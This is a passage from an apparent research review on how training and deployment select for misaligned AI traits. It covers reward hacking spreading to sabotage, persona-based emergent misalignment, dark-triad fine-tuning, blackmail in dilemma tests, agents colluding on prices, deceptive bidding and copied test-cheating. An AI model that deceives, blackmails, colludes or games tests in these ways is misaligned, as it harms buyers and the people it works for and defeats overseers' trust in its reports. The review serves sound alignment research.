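Breeders know the general effect well, and the Price equation covers it. Suppose half of the cheaters in a population are also saboteurs, compared with a tenth of the rest, and that only cheating affects fitness. If selection raises the share of cheaters from 10 to 30 percent, the share of saboteurs rises from 14 to 22 percent. The 8-point rise is the 20-point rise in cheating multiplied by 0.4, the difference between the two rates of sabotage. In general, with faithful copying,

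Cov(w, sabotage) = b × Cov(w, cheating)

where b is that difference. The covariance between fitness and sabotage is positive, so this counts as adversarial selection even though sabotage does nothing for fitness.

Coding practice differs from this population because a model trying to pass a test has no occasion to sabotage safety research, so the rewarded attempts need not contain any sabotage for selection to increase. The two traits must be linked inside the network, by some computation that produces cheating in one setting and sabotage in another. Rewarding the cheating strengthens that computation, and the sabotage appears later, when an occasion arises. Strictly speaking, selection acts on the computation, and the sabotage is new variation. Developers who notice the sabotage can then select against it by retraining or withdrawing the model.

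### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues suggest what that computation might be. By predicting text, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and earlier AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant, so training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. A character who cheats on coding tasks is more likely than an honest one to be subversive or malicious, so training on cheating makes those traits more prominent too.

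The same reasoning applies to cases that involve no malice. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then generated the claim that the United States has 38 states, although its training on bird names included nothing about the number of states. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and the model's other answers shifted to fit that period too.

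A remedy called inoculation prompting tests the idea more directly. Developers keep the cheating in the training examples but request it in the prompt. When Anthropic did this, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Anthropic compares it to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. In the equation above, the reward for cheating is unchanged but b falls to about zero. But the model might have learned to misbehave only when asked to, which would also keep the habit out of other settings, so the result doesn't establish that personas are the reason.

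Evidence from inside networks supports the persona explanation more specifically. Marks and colleagues describe work on OpenAI's GPT-4o in which researchers found an internal feature (a recurring pattern of activity) that grew stronger when narrow training made the model broadly misaligned. Misbehaviour increased when they amplified the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be biased, since features that persist from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates.

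Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. In one experiment, they wrote a message in which the user said they would pose a harmless probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message from just before the result, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many such pairs of tasks, the underlying pretrained model typically gave each result about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's words, which counts against the view that the network merely simulates characters and has no preferences apart from theirs, but Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this settle the matter.

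More reinforcement learning could further weaken the persona account. Networks that start from random settings can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples, so goal-directed behaviour does not need a persona. Marks and colleagues did not find the persona account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could plausibly become so. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a related objection to its own programme, which is that adjusting personas may not control certain tendencies if strong enough optimisation always produces them because they are useful. Reward would then favour those traits directly, not just through their correlation with a rewarded trait.

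### Thirty-six questionnaire items

Very little training may be enough to bring out a group of traits. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied three traits that psychologists group together: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people for gain. They trained models to give the most extreme answer to every item on standard questionnaires for each trait. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items, and a combined set had about 140. They adjusted the items so that half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", which kept the models from learning just to agree.

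They did this with seven base models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, then tested the trained models with a different questionnaire, moral dilemmas and a game about lying. Training on any one of the three traits raised scores on all three. In dilemmas where almost any moral view would reject the harmful action, the original models endorsed it 22.3 percent of the time and those trained on Machiavellianism 54.0 percent. Given three chances to lie for gain at someone else's expense, the original models lied 1.03 times on average and those trained on narcissism 1.62 times. Models trained on the opposite answers scored lower than the originals on all three traits.

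This is supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, so no reward selected for the dark traits. The result supports the idea that antisocial traits are stored together and can be brought out together, but it is weaker evidence that they would spread from an innocent-looking task. Strongly agreeing with statements in favour of manipulation is already close to endorsing lies, whereas cheating on code has much less in common with world domination. The tests also asked only for numbers or yes-or-no choices. Training on short answers had left the models of limited use for anything else, and nobody observed them carrying out a real deception.

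### Good traits that carry over

If traits are learned together, teaching a model one good trait should also teach it others. This happened when OpenAI rewarded good conduct in health conversations and saw improvements in other areas. Kutasov and colleagues looked for the training that generalized best. In their main test, Claude Sonnet 4 faced fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did one of these things in 22 percent of runs.

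They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 percent. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1 percent. They then tried examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These also brought the rate to about 1 percent, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a separate, broader assessment.

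The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 percent when the examples were prepared without the last step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour their earlier training documents contained.

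Good behaviour can also fail to carry over to new situations, and a test can hide this failure if the model trained on similar cases. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling a blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining also did not protect a model from becoming broadly misaligned when it later trained on narrow bad examples.

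A correlated good trait is also vulnerable if reward works against it. Kutasov and colleagues checked that their improvements survived reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which pushes in the same direction. But they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it, where selection would directly favor cheating.

Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but serious misbehaviour has continued. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. The causes of such behaviour are also getting harder to trace, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore now focuses more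 on examining models' internal activity, to find out what caused a particular action and to predict how training will change a model's behaviour.

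## Training agents against one another

When an agent trains among other learning agents, its task keeps changing. An opponent learns from its losses, so a move that wins early in training may lose later, whereas the hidden tests for a coding problem stay the same however often a model attempts it. If an agent's score depends on how the others do, it can also raise that score by worsening their results instead of improving its own.

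A spiteful agent wants to frustrate others as an end in itself, so an agent that spoils others' results only when this helps it is ruthless but not spiteful. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, count vengefulness and hostility to one group as forms of spite. They are mainly concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems. A fight usually destroys things that both sides want, which gives each side a reason to settle, but a spiteful agent minds the destruction less because the other side is losing too. Macé and colleagues also expect spite to last once an agent has it, since agents generally act to preserve their own preferences.

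### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite. In the first, spite works as a commitment device. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard example of a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel, so the other driver can only swerve or crash. A known taste for harming opponents can also make rivals give way, because they expect the agent to fight even at a loss. The taste survives because it has this effect on rivals.

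Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward, even when it doesn't affect anyone's beliefs. If training keeps only the highest scorer, hurting the others improves an agent's chances. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's loss is the other's gain. An agent that wants to win therefore plays the same way as one that wants its opponent to lose, so training on the result cannot favour either motive.

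The third route is imitation of people. A model can learn vengefulness from their writing and demonstrations. Macé and colleagues cite economic games in which players take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

The last route is failed generalisation, in which an agent learns a useful deterrent and then applies it too widely or too harshly. For example, two agents may cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Neither betrays the other, so the punishment never happens during training and nothing selects against its severity. After deployment, another agent could break an agreement by accident and be punished permanently.

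These are arguments about what training could favour, and Macé and colleagues report no experiment. However, economists and biologists have worked out the conditions for the commitment and proxy routes in some detail.

### Judging an agent against its rivals

Suppose an agent can do something that costs it 1 point and costs one rival 3. Judged on its own score, it should never do this. Now suppose the developer judges each of n agents by how far its score exceeds the average of the other n − 1. The rival's loss lowers that average by 3/(n − 1), so the agent's standing changes by

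3/(n − 1) − 1

which is positive only with fewer than four agents.

| Number of agents | Change in own score | Change in score relative to the others' average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −0.67 |
| 100 | −1 | −0.97 |

More generally, in a group of n agents, an act that lowers the agent's own score by c and one rival's score by h benefits the agent if n is less than 1 + h/c. A larger group reduces the effect on the rivals' average only when the harm falls on a single rival. An act that lowered every rival's score by 3 points would lower their average by 3 in a group of any size.

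Winner-takes-all selection keeps only the top scorer, so the average no longer matters. If the agent in second place harms the leader in the same way, it gains 2 points on the leader. It then wins if it was less than 2 points behind and no third agent is close enough to overtake it, whether there are three agents or three thousand. An agent far down the ranking gains nothing. In a large population, harming one rival is pointless when agents are scored against the average, but winner-takes-all selection still rewards it when that rival is keeping the agent out of first place.

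The biological version of this argument concerns evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is stable if a rare newcomer using a different one does no better than the individuals already following it. The usual theory assumes an infinite population, in which hurting one individual leaves the average unchanged. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the theory to finite populations and found that stable strategies there are "spiteful", meaning they lower competitors' payoffs as well as raising the player's own. The effect is stronger in smaller populations. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) similarly finds that spite in a bargaining game becomes less frequent in the long run as the population grows.

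The pressure depends on which agents each agent is compared with, so a large population alone does not remove it. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, distinguishes the players in an agent's own game from players in other games whose results also enter the comparison. If a developer runs 500 two-agent matches and ranks all 1,000 agents together, a victim's loss of 3 points lowers the average score of the attacker's 999 competitors by only 3/999 of a point, so the harmful act is not worthwhile. If the developer instead scores each match by who won, each agent is compared only with its opponent, however many matches are run.

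### Two firms in one market

A market with two sellers shows how relative scoring affects everyone else. Let the price be p = a − Q, where Q is the total quantity on sale, and let production cost nothing. A firm that produces q while its rival produces r earns a profit of q(a − q − r). For a given r, this is highest at q = (a − r)/2, so when each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output, both produce a/3.

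Now judge each firm by how much more it earns than its rival. Its lead is

(q − r)(a − q − r) = q(a − q) − r(a − r)

and only the first term depends on its own output. That term is highest at q = a/2, whatever the rival does. Two firms judged this way together produce a, and the price falls to zero.

The table uses a = 12. Buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay, which here is Q²/2.

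| What the firms maximise | Outputs | Price | Profits | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint profit | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 | 18 |
| Own profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| One its lead, the other its profit | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 |
| Both their lead | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 72 |

Buyers do best when two competing firms are most hostile to each other. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, describe a company that offers a bonus to whichever of its two plant managers earns more. They prove that the contest drives the price down to the cost of production and leaves the company with no profit. They call this Schaffer's paradox, after Schaffer (1989), who argued in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm can outlast its competitors by hurting them more than it hurts itself. The effect is milder if the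 two products differ. Switching from the contest to ordinary profit-seeking cuts output by a third when the products are identical, but by a fifth when they are half as substitutable.

Firms need not be spiteful for this to happen. When the price is above cost, a firm that produces more than its rival earns more, so output also tends to rise if every firm copies the most profitable one. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) show in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that in theory the slightest difference in firms' costs undoes this result, but the prediction that price equals cost still matched the outcome of their experiments well.

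Buyers benefit here only because the firms hurt each other by selling goods cheaply. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's idea to small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries, who can share a resource or fight over it. Evolutionarily stable preferences lead these players to reject some peaceful divisions they would otherwise accept, and the resulting fighting gives bystanders no benefit comparable to lower prices.

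### When a distorted preference pays

The third row of the table shows the commitment route. The firm that cares about its lead earns 18, more than the 16 it would earn by pursuing profit directly, because its rival expects it to produce 6 and cuts back to 3. If the rival didn't know and kept producing 4, the price would be 2 and the aggressive firm would earn only 12. That is still more than the rival's 8, so relative scoring would favour the aggressive firm either way. A developer who scored the firm on its own profit would favour it only if the rival could see what it wanted.

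Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that something like this happens in almost every game. For almost any way of distorting a player's preferences away from its real payoff, some degree of distortion helps the player because of how opponents respond. A small distortion moves the player only slightly from its best action, which barely lowers its payoff, while the opponent's response can change its payoff much more. In the two-firm market, if one firm puts a weight of 0.1 on reducing its rival's profit, it produces 4.26 instead of 4. It would lose 0.07 in profit if the rival didn't respond, but the rival cuts its output to 3.87, and the firm ends up with 0.48 more profit than it had without the distortion.

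The helpful distortion in the theorem is spite in some games and altruism in others. Spite tends to help where one player's acting more aggressively reduces the other's return from doing the same, as in Chicken or the market above. Economists call this relationship strategic substitution.

The result also relies on opponents being able to observe preferences, at least roughly, so agents that disguise their preferences could undermine it. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models the ability to deceive others about one's preferences as evolving together with those preferences. Equally sophisticated players read each other correctly, and essentially only outcomes that maximise the players' total payoff can be stable. In a population stuck in mutual harm, newcomers could treat the incumbents as everyone else does but cooperate with one another, and so spread.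 An outcome that maximises total payoff survives if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

This is an argument against permanent mutual spite, but it assumes an infinite population and so leaves out the pressure that Schaffer found in small ones. Outsiders can still lose, because the total it maximises counts only the players. In the two-firm market, that leads to the first row of the table, where buyers do worst.

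### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing programs can learn to charge high prices without being told to. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed this with Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to. Their programs learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, which they gradually reversed over several periods. This retaliation made undercutting no longer worthwhile. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them.

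Language models do not need the training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating, and the agents could communicate only through prices. With the experiment's demand curve and a unit cost of 1, firms maximising only current-period profit would charge about 1.47. A monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 50% more.

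Fish and colleagues ran 21 sessions with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that repeated the importance of profit produced profits close to a monopolist's. The other prompt, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, led to lower prices than the first. The main findings also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound sessions to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose substantially, so the written plans affect what the agents charge. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, which suggests that concern about price wars was one influence among several. Agents also followed a pattern of retaliation, tending to lower their prices after a rival's cut and raise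 them after a rival's increase.

The Q-learning programs learned this behaviour from playing each other. The language models' weights did not change during the game, so their tendency must come from earlier training. Fish and colleagues do not settle which part. Their experiment is therefore only weak evidence that training agents against one another selects for the behaviour, though it is good evidence that language-model agents can harm buyers.

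Training pricing programs together does not usually lead to high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. They tested all 28 pairings of seven standard learning algorithms, including each algorithm against itself, and ran each market for ten million periods. One of the algorithms, UCB, favours options it has tried too rarely to judge. Prices ended up competitive in 20 of the 21 markets without UCB and in five of the seven with it. When UCB played itself, the price stayed at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the highest allowed price (1).

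However, markets in which neither program could learn from its rival's prices took a median of 600,000 periods to become competitive. Two shops that changed prices every hour would need 68 years, so their customers might benefit little from convergence in theory.

Bichler and colleagues found that language models in the same market set prices differently depending on how they were deployed. Agents that chose a price every period after seeing the full price history could keep prices high when they faced each other. Agents that worked from summaries and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. An inspector who checked only the model and the prompt could therefore miss the cause of a high price. Agents can also cooperate by splitting a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language model agents that chose quantities of several goods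 divided the goods among themselves.

Hostility between agents and harm to people therefore don't always occur together. A test that measured only aggression towards other agents would rate the two sellers in the first row of the earlier table above the two in the last, although the first pair's customers would be much worse off.

### Arms races

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. In a well-known early case, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI built a game of hide-and-seek in 2019 that rewarded one team of simulated agents for staying out of sight and the other for finding them. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then began locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. The game didn't reward agents for using boxes or ramps. They learned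 to use them because each team's success gave the other a new problem to solve.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar race with a language model writing the competitors. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini proposed changes to warriors, and an evolutionary search kept the warriors that did best against the champions of earlier rounds. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

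As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human warriors, 96.3 percent lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9 percent of them, because each had adapted to its own opponent. When warriors were instead evolved over successive rounds against a growing list of champions, they became better against human programs they had never faced. Across 96 runs with different starting points, their behaviour also became more alike, though their code did not. This convergence was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs.

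Arms races can produce cycles instead of progress. If warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a lineage can win every new match without improving overall. Training against the last ten champions instead of only the latest reduced such cycles by 77 percent. Selection therefore depends on which opponents a developer keeps in the pool, and a rising win rate against current opponents may only reflect a cycle.

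Core War also shows how a game can reward destruction even though each competitor's score counts only its own reward. The surviving warriors divide a fixed amount of reward at every step. If both warriors survive a two-warrior battle, each gets 1 point. If one destroys the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5. The warriors are short programs that have no motives, so the game selects for harm without spite. A more capable agent trained on similar rewards might learn a motive that fits them.

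### Is this a dangerous way to build general AI?

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo claims that multi-agent training is among the most dangerous ways to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. Humans plausibly developed deception, manipulation and hunger for power by competing with one another. Ngo thinks systems trained to answer questions or do other limited tasks would probably be safer and less goal-directed.

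Another claim is that the usual safety methods would fail in such training. Most of them depend on a well-chosen reward, but agents in an open-ended world learn many things that their reward specifies only indirectly, much as humans developed language though evolution selected them for reproduction. Good behaviour is also hard to define in a simulated world that contains nothing like the jobs people want done. Ngo's worry that brief later training might not undo the hoarding agent's old drives applies here too. A further claim is that multi-agent training makes new safety techniques possible, such as teaching agents the norms of a group. Ngo doesn't endorse all eight claims as stated.

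One commenter objected that honesty arose in humans through the same competition as deception, so removing other agents might remove the pressure for both. Another replied that honesty evolved because groups found ways to make liars worse off, and that these conditions are fragile. They then discussed J.B.S. Haldane's argument about altruism toward relatives. A gene that makes people take a one-in-ten risk of drowning to save a sibling spreads, because the sibling has an even chance of carrying it, so on average five copies are saved for each one lost. By the same logic, agents that share most of their weights might evolve to be honest with one another, but this would not extend to humans, who are not their relatives.

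The claim also matters less if developers don't build AGI by training agents against one another. Ngo considered multi-agent training one of the most likely routes, citing AlphaGo and the game-playing system OpenAI Five. Since then, developers have trained the leading language models mostly to predict text and to earn rewards on individual tasks, and some of them cheat and hide things anyway. A fair test would train matched agents with and without rivals and compare their behavior on the same later tasks. Neither the pricing experiments nor Core War provides that comparison, so the claim still rests on a plausible argument from human history.

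### Remedies and their costs

Macé and colleagues propose judging agents on absolute performance instead of relative performance. This works completely in the earlier example, because the harmful act then loses the agent a point and gains it nothing. But a developer who lets candidates compete with each other and keeps the highest scorer is still selecting on relative performance, whatever the score measures. Testing each candidate against fixed opponents that are not candidates would avoid this. Absolute scoring also does little against spite as a commitment, because the aggressive firm's own profit was higher, at 18 instead of 16. In markets it can hurt buyers, since two firms charge 4 when judged on their own profits but nothing when judged on their lead over each other.

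Macé and colleagues also suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding harm, and removing games with strategic substitution. Absolute scoring could not help in a zero-sum game, because a player can score only at someone else's expense. But some safety methods are also zero-sum. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides to help a human judge find the truth. Macé and colleagues would exempt such methods.

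A prosocial reward gives an agent some credit for benefiting others. In the example with two agents, the harmful act raises the agent's relative score by 2 and causes the rival a loss of 3, so the agent no longer gains from the act once the reward gives the rival's loss a weight above two-thirds. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) reports that a group of altruists can end up with a lower total payoff than a selfish group, although only at unstable equilibria. The more practical problem is whom the reward includes. Two firms that weigh each other's profit as heavily as their own will charge the monopoly price of 6, so developers would have to include buyers in the reward as well.

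Macé and colleagues think that reducing spite matters most if other attempts to give an AI the intended goals have failed, but it is unclear how much control developers would have in that case. If an AI's final goals develop from its early drives, developers need to predict which drives their training produces and which of them last. If early drives don't matter, the choice of reward could still help, as long as training doesn't favour systems that only pretend to have the goals developers are training for.

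A less spiteful agent may also be easier to exploit. In the two-firm market, a firm that commits to producing 6 earns 18 if its rival backs down and nothing if the rival also commits to 6, so firms have more reason to commit against a rival known for backing down. Macé and colleagues accept that an AI with good goals might get worse deals from competitors who thought it less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, because competitors may know little about what shaped the AI's preferences or may already have committed themselves. The first reason would be weaker if AI systems could check one another's internal workings, as Clifton thinks they might.

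An agent that punishes only to deter could keep most of the protection that a vengeful agent has, without wanting harm for its own sake. Developers would then need a test to tell the two apart, and Macé and colleagues list such tests among the unsolved problems.

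## Deployed agents that copy what succeeds

Selection can continue among running agents after developers have stopped training the model. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model and its surroundings, which include memory, tools, skills, prompts and workflows, and says the agent evolves when either part changes. Suppose a firm runs a hundred copies of one model with different prompts, drops the prompts that lose money and reuses the profitable ones with small edits. The weights never change, but the prompts vary, pass to successors and spread at different rates.

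Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran markets of this kind. In each, 20 agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). They earned 100 units for any answer and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. Each bankrupt agent's replacement received a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so they needed 80 percent accuracy to break even. Another charged 1 unit per token of output and ignored mistakes. A neutral version had no payments and replaced two agents at random each round.

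| Market | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Nobody told the agents the payment rule, and they had no memory or feedback, so none of them could have planned the change. In the second market, accuracy collapsed although nothing penalised it. Agents that write less show less of their working and make more mistakes, so inaccuracy spread along with brevity. In eight of that market's ten runs, every surviving prompt descended from a single founder.

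The neutral version measures the effect of rewording alone, which is the transmission term of the Price equation. Its rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording tends to make prompts more careful. If so, selection caused only part of the gain in the first market and worked against that tendency in the second.

### When success depends on numbers

Selection is frequency-dependent when a strategy's success depends on how common it is. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If agents meet at random to play once and 99 percent of them are cooperators, a defector averages 4.96 points and a cooperator 2.97, so defectors multiply. As they spread, they meet fewer cooperators and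 their average falls towards 1, but they still outscore cooperators at every stage. Selection therefore lowers the population's average from about 3 points to 1.

Now let each pair play ten rounds, and replace the cooperators with reciprocators, which cooperate first and then repeat their partner's last move. Two reciprocators get 30 points each, and two defectors get 10 each. When the types meet, the reciprocator loses the first round and then defects too, ending with 9 points to the defector's 14. If x is the share of reciprocators, the average scores are

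reciprocators: 30x + 9(1 − x)

defectors: 14x + 10(1 − x)

Reciprocators score higher and take over if their share of the population, x, is above 1/17, or about 6 percent. Below that, they die out. With n rounds per pair, the threshold is 1/(2n − 3).

| Rounds per pair | Share of reciprocators needed to spread |
|---|---|
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 50 | 1% |

Reciprocity succeeds more as it becomes more common, unlike a trick that works only while it is rare. Two populations with the same rules can therefore end up in opposite states because they started with different mixes of strategies.

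Whether cooperation spreads among strategies written by language models can depend on how many cooperators there are at the start. For *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, then ran them as programs in 1,000-round matches. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a standard prompt, the cooperative programs outscored the aggressive ones against both kinds of opponent, so cooperation could spread from any starting share. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a prompt that disguised the game as an everyday situation such as a trade negotiation, the cooperative programs averaged 0.99 points per round against aggressive opponents, while the aggressive programs averaged 1.29. Against cooperative opponents, the averages were 2.57 and 1.80. Based on these scores,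 and leaving aside the neutral programs, cooperation would spread only if cooperators started at more than about 28 percent of the population.

Zúñiga Bolívar also simulated populations of 12 agents in which higher-scoring attitudes were more likely to spread, until only one attitude remained. With those Gemini strategies, selection worked against aggression when all attitudes started with equal numbers. Aggression took over in 24 percent of these runs, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, selection had almost no effect, and aggression took over in 65 percent of runs, compared with 67 percent expected by chance.

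In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), eight agents using the model Qwen3-8B played a game in which they chose whether to collude in each of three rounds. Colluders' capital grew by 20 percent if their number reached a threshold and shrank by 20 percent otherwise, while everyone else's stayed the same. After each round, all the agents saw the others' choices and the results. With a threshold of four, training against collusion reduced its initial rate from 76.8 to 35.7 percent. But at thresholds of two or four, early successes led more agents to collude in later rounds. At six or eight, early failures often brought collusion close to zero. The agents could have worked out their best choice from the rules and the expected number of colluders, so their behavior was probably a mixture of copying and calculation.

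### Cooperation over generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let agents pass strategies down directly. In their donor game, one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Each generation had 12 agents using the same model. They played 12 rounds with partners they had never met. The richest six survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and fell among GPT-4o agents.

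Claude's success was less reliable than its average suggests, because two of its five runs failed. First-generation agents gave away an average of 44 and 47 percent of their resources in the failed runs, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that success requires a threshold level of initial generosity, which would fit frequency-dependent selection, though five runs are too few to establish this. They also could not rule out that Claude wrote more generous strategies each time it revised the survivors' advice. A neutral version of the experiment, like that of Pilgrim and colleagues, would have separated this effect from selection.

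The ranking of model families has not held up in later work, although the games differ. Zúñiga Bolívar found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four newer models. In runs with balanced starts and no errors, cooperation won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. But Zúñiga Bolívar also cites simulations by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes for the group worse. The studies used different selection rules and population sizes, and nobody has yet established which difference explains the conflict.

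### Agents that learn from their own results

An agent can also revise its own strategy after seeing what worked. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes agents more deceptive. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents, each with a private profile of its true abilities, bid for a contract. A client agent chose the winner based on what the bidders said, and an auditor agent compared their claims with the profiles. After a session, each of six models reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions, either freely or with guidance towards honesty or deception.

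When the models reflected freely and nobody had mentioned deception, their win rates rose from 2–10 percent to 20–48 percent. The share of turns containing a false claim also rose, from 36–64 percent to 48–78 percent. The experiment does not establish Ying and colleagues' conclusion that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, because the agents revised their strategies only once and there was no population for a rare alternative strategy to enter. Deception was also common from the start, with a falsehood in at least 84 percent of sessions.

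Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid when guided towards honesty. Yet the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi K2, against about 3.7 from unguided agents. More importantly, when agents took strategies learned in one scenario into nine others, deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won every bid, whereas honesty-guided Qwen won 67 percent. If agents shared strategies across jobs, a lie that worked on any job could spread further than an honest pitch suited to only one.

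An agent can also lose a useful habit when it learns from an unrepresentative record. Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. The tool used more resources than answering directly but helped with hard problems. They then gave the model easy problems, which it could usually solve without the tool, and kept the results in its context. After five easy problems, its tool use on hard ones had fallen from 57 to 17 percent and its accuracy from 59 to 45 percent. This change occurred within one agent, but if a company gave the same record to its new agents, they would also use the tool too rarely on hard problems.

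### Cheating that spreads through shared work

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents pick up cheating from their teammates. The 17 experiments gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions banned tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. In most experiments, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and could read a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

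When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid also showed agents identical cheats with different labels. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw one cheated. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

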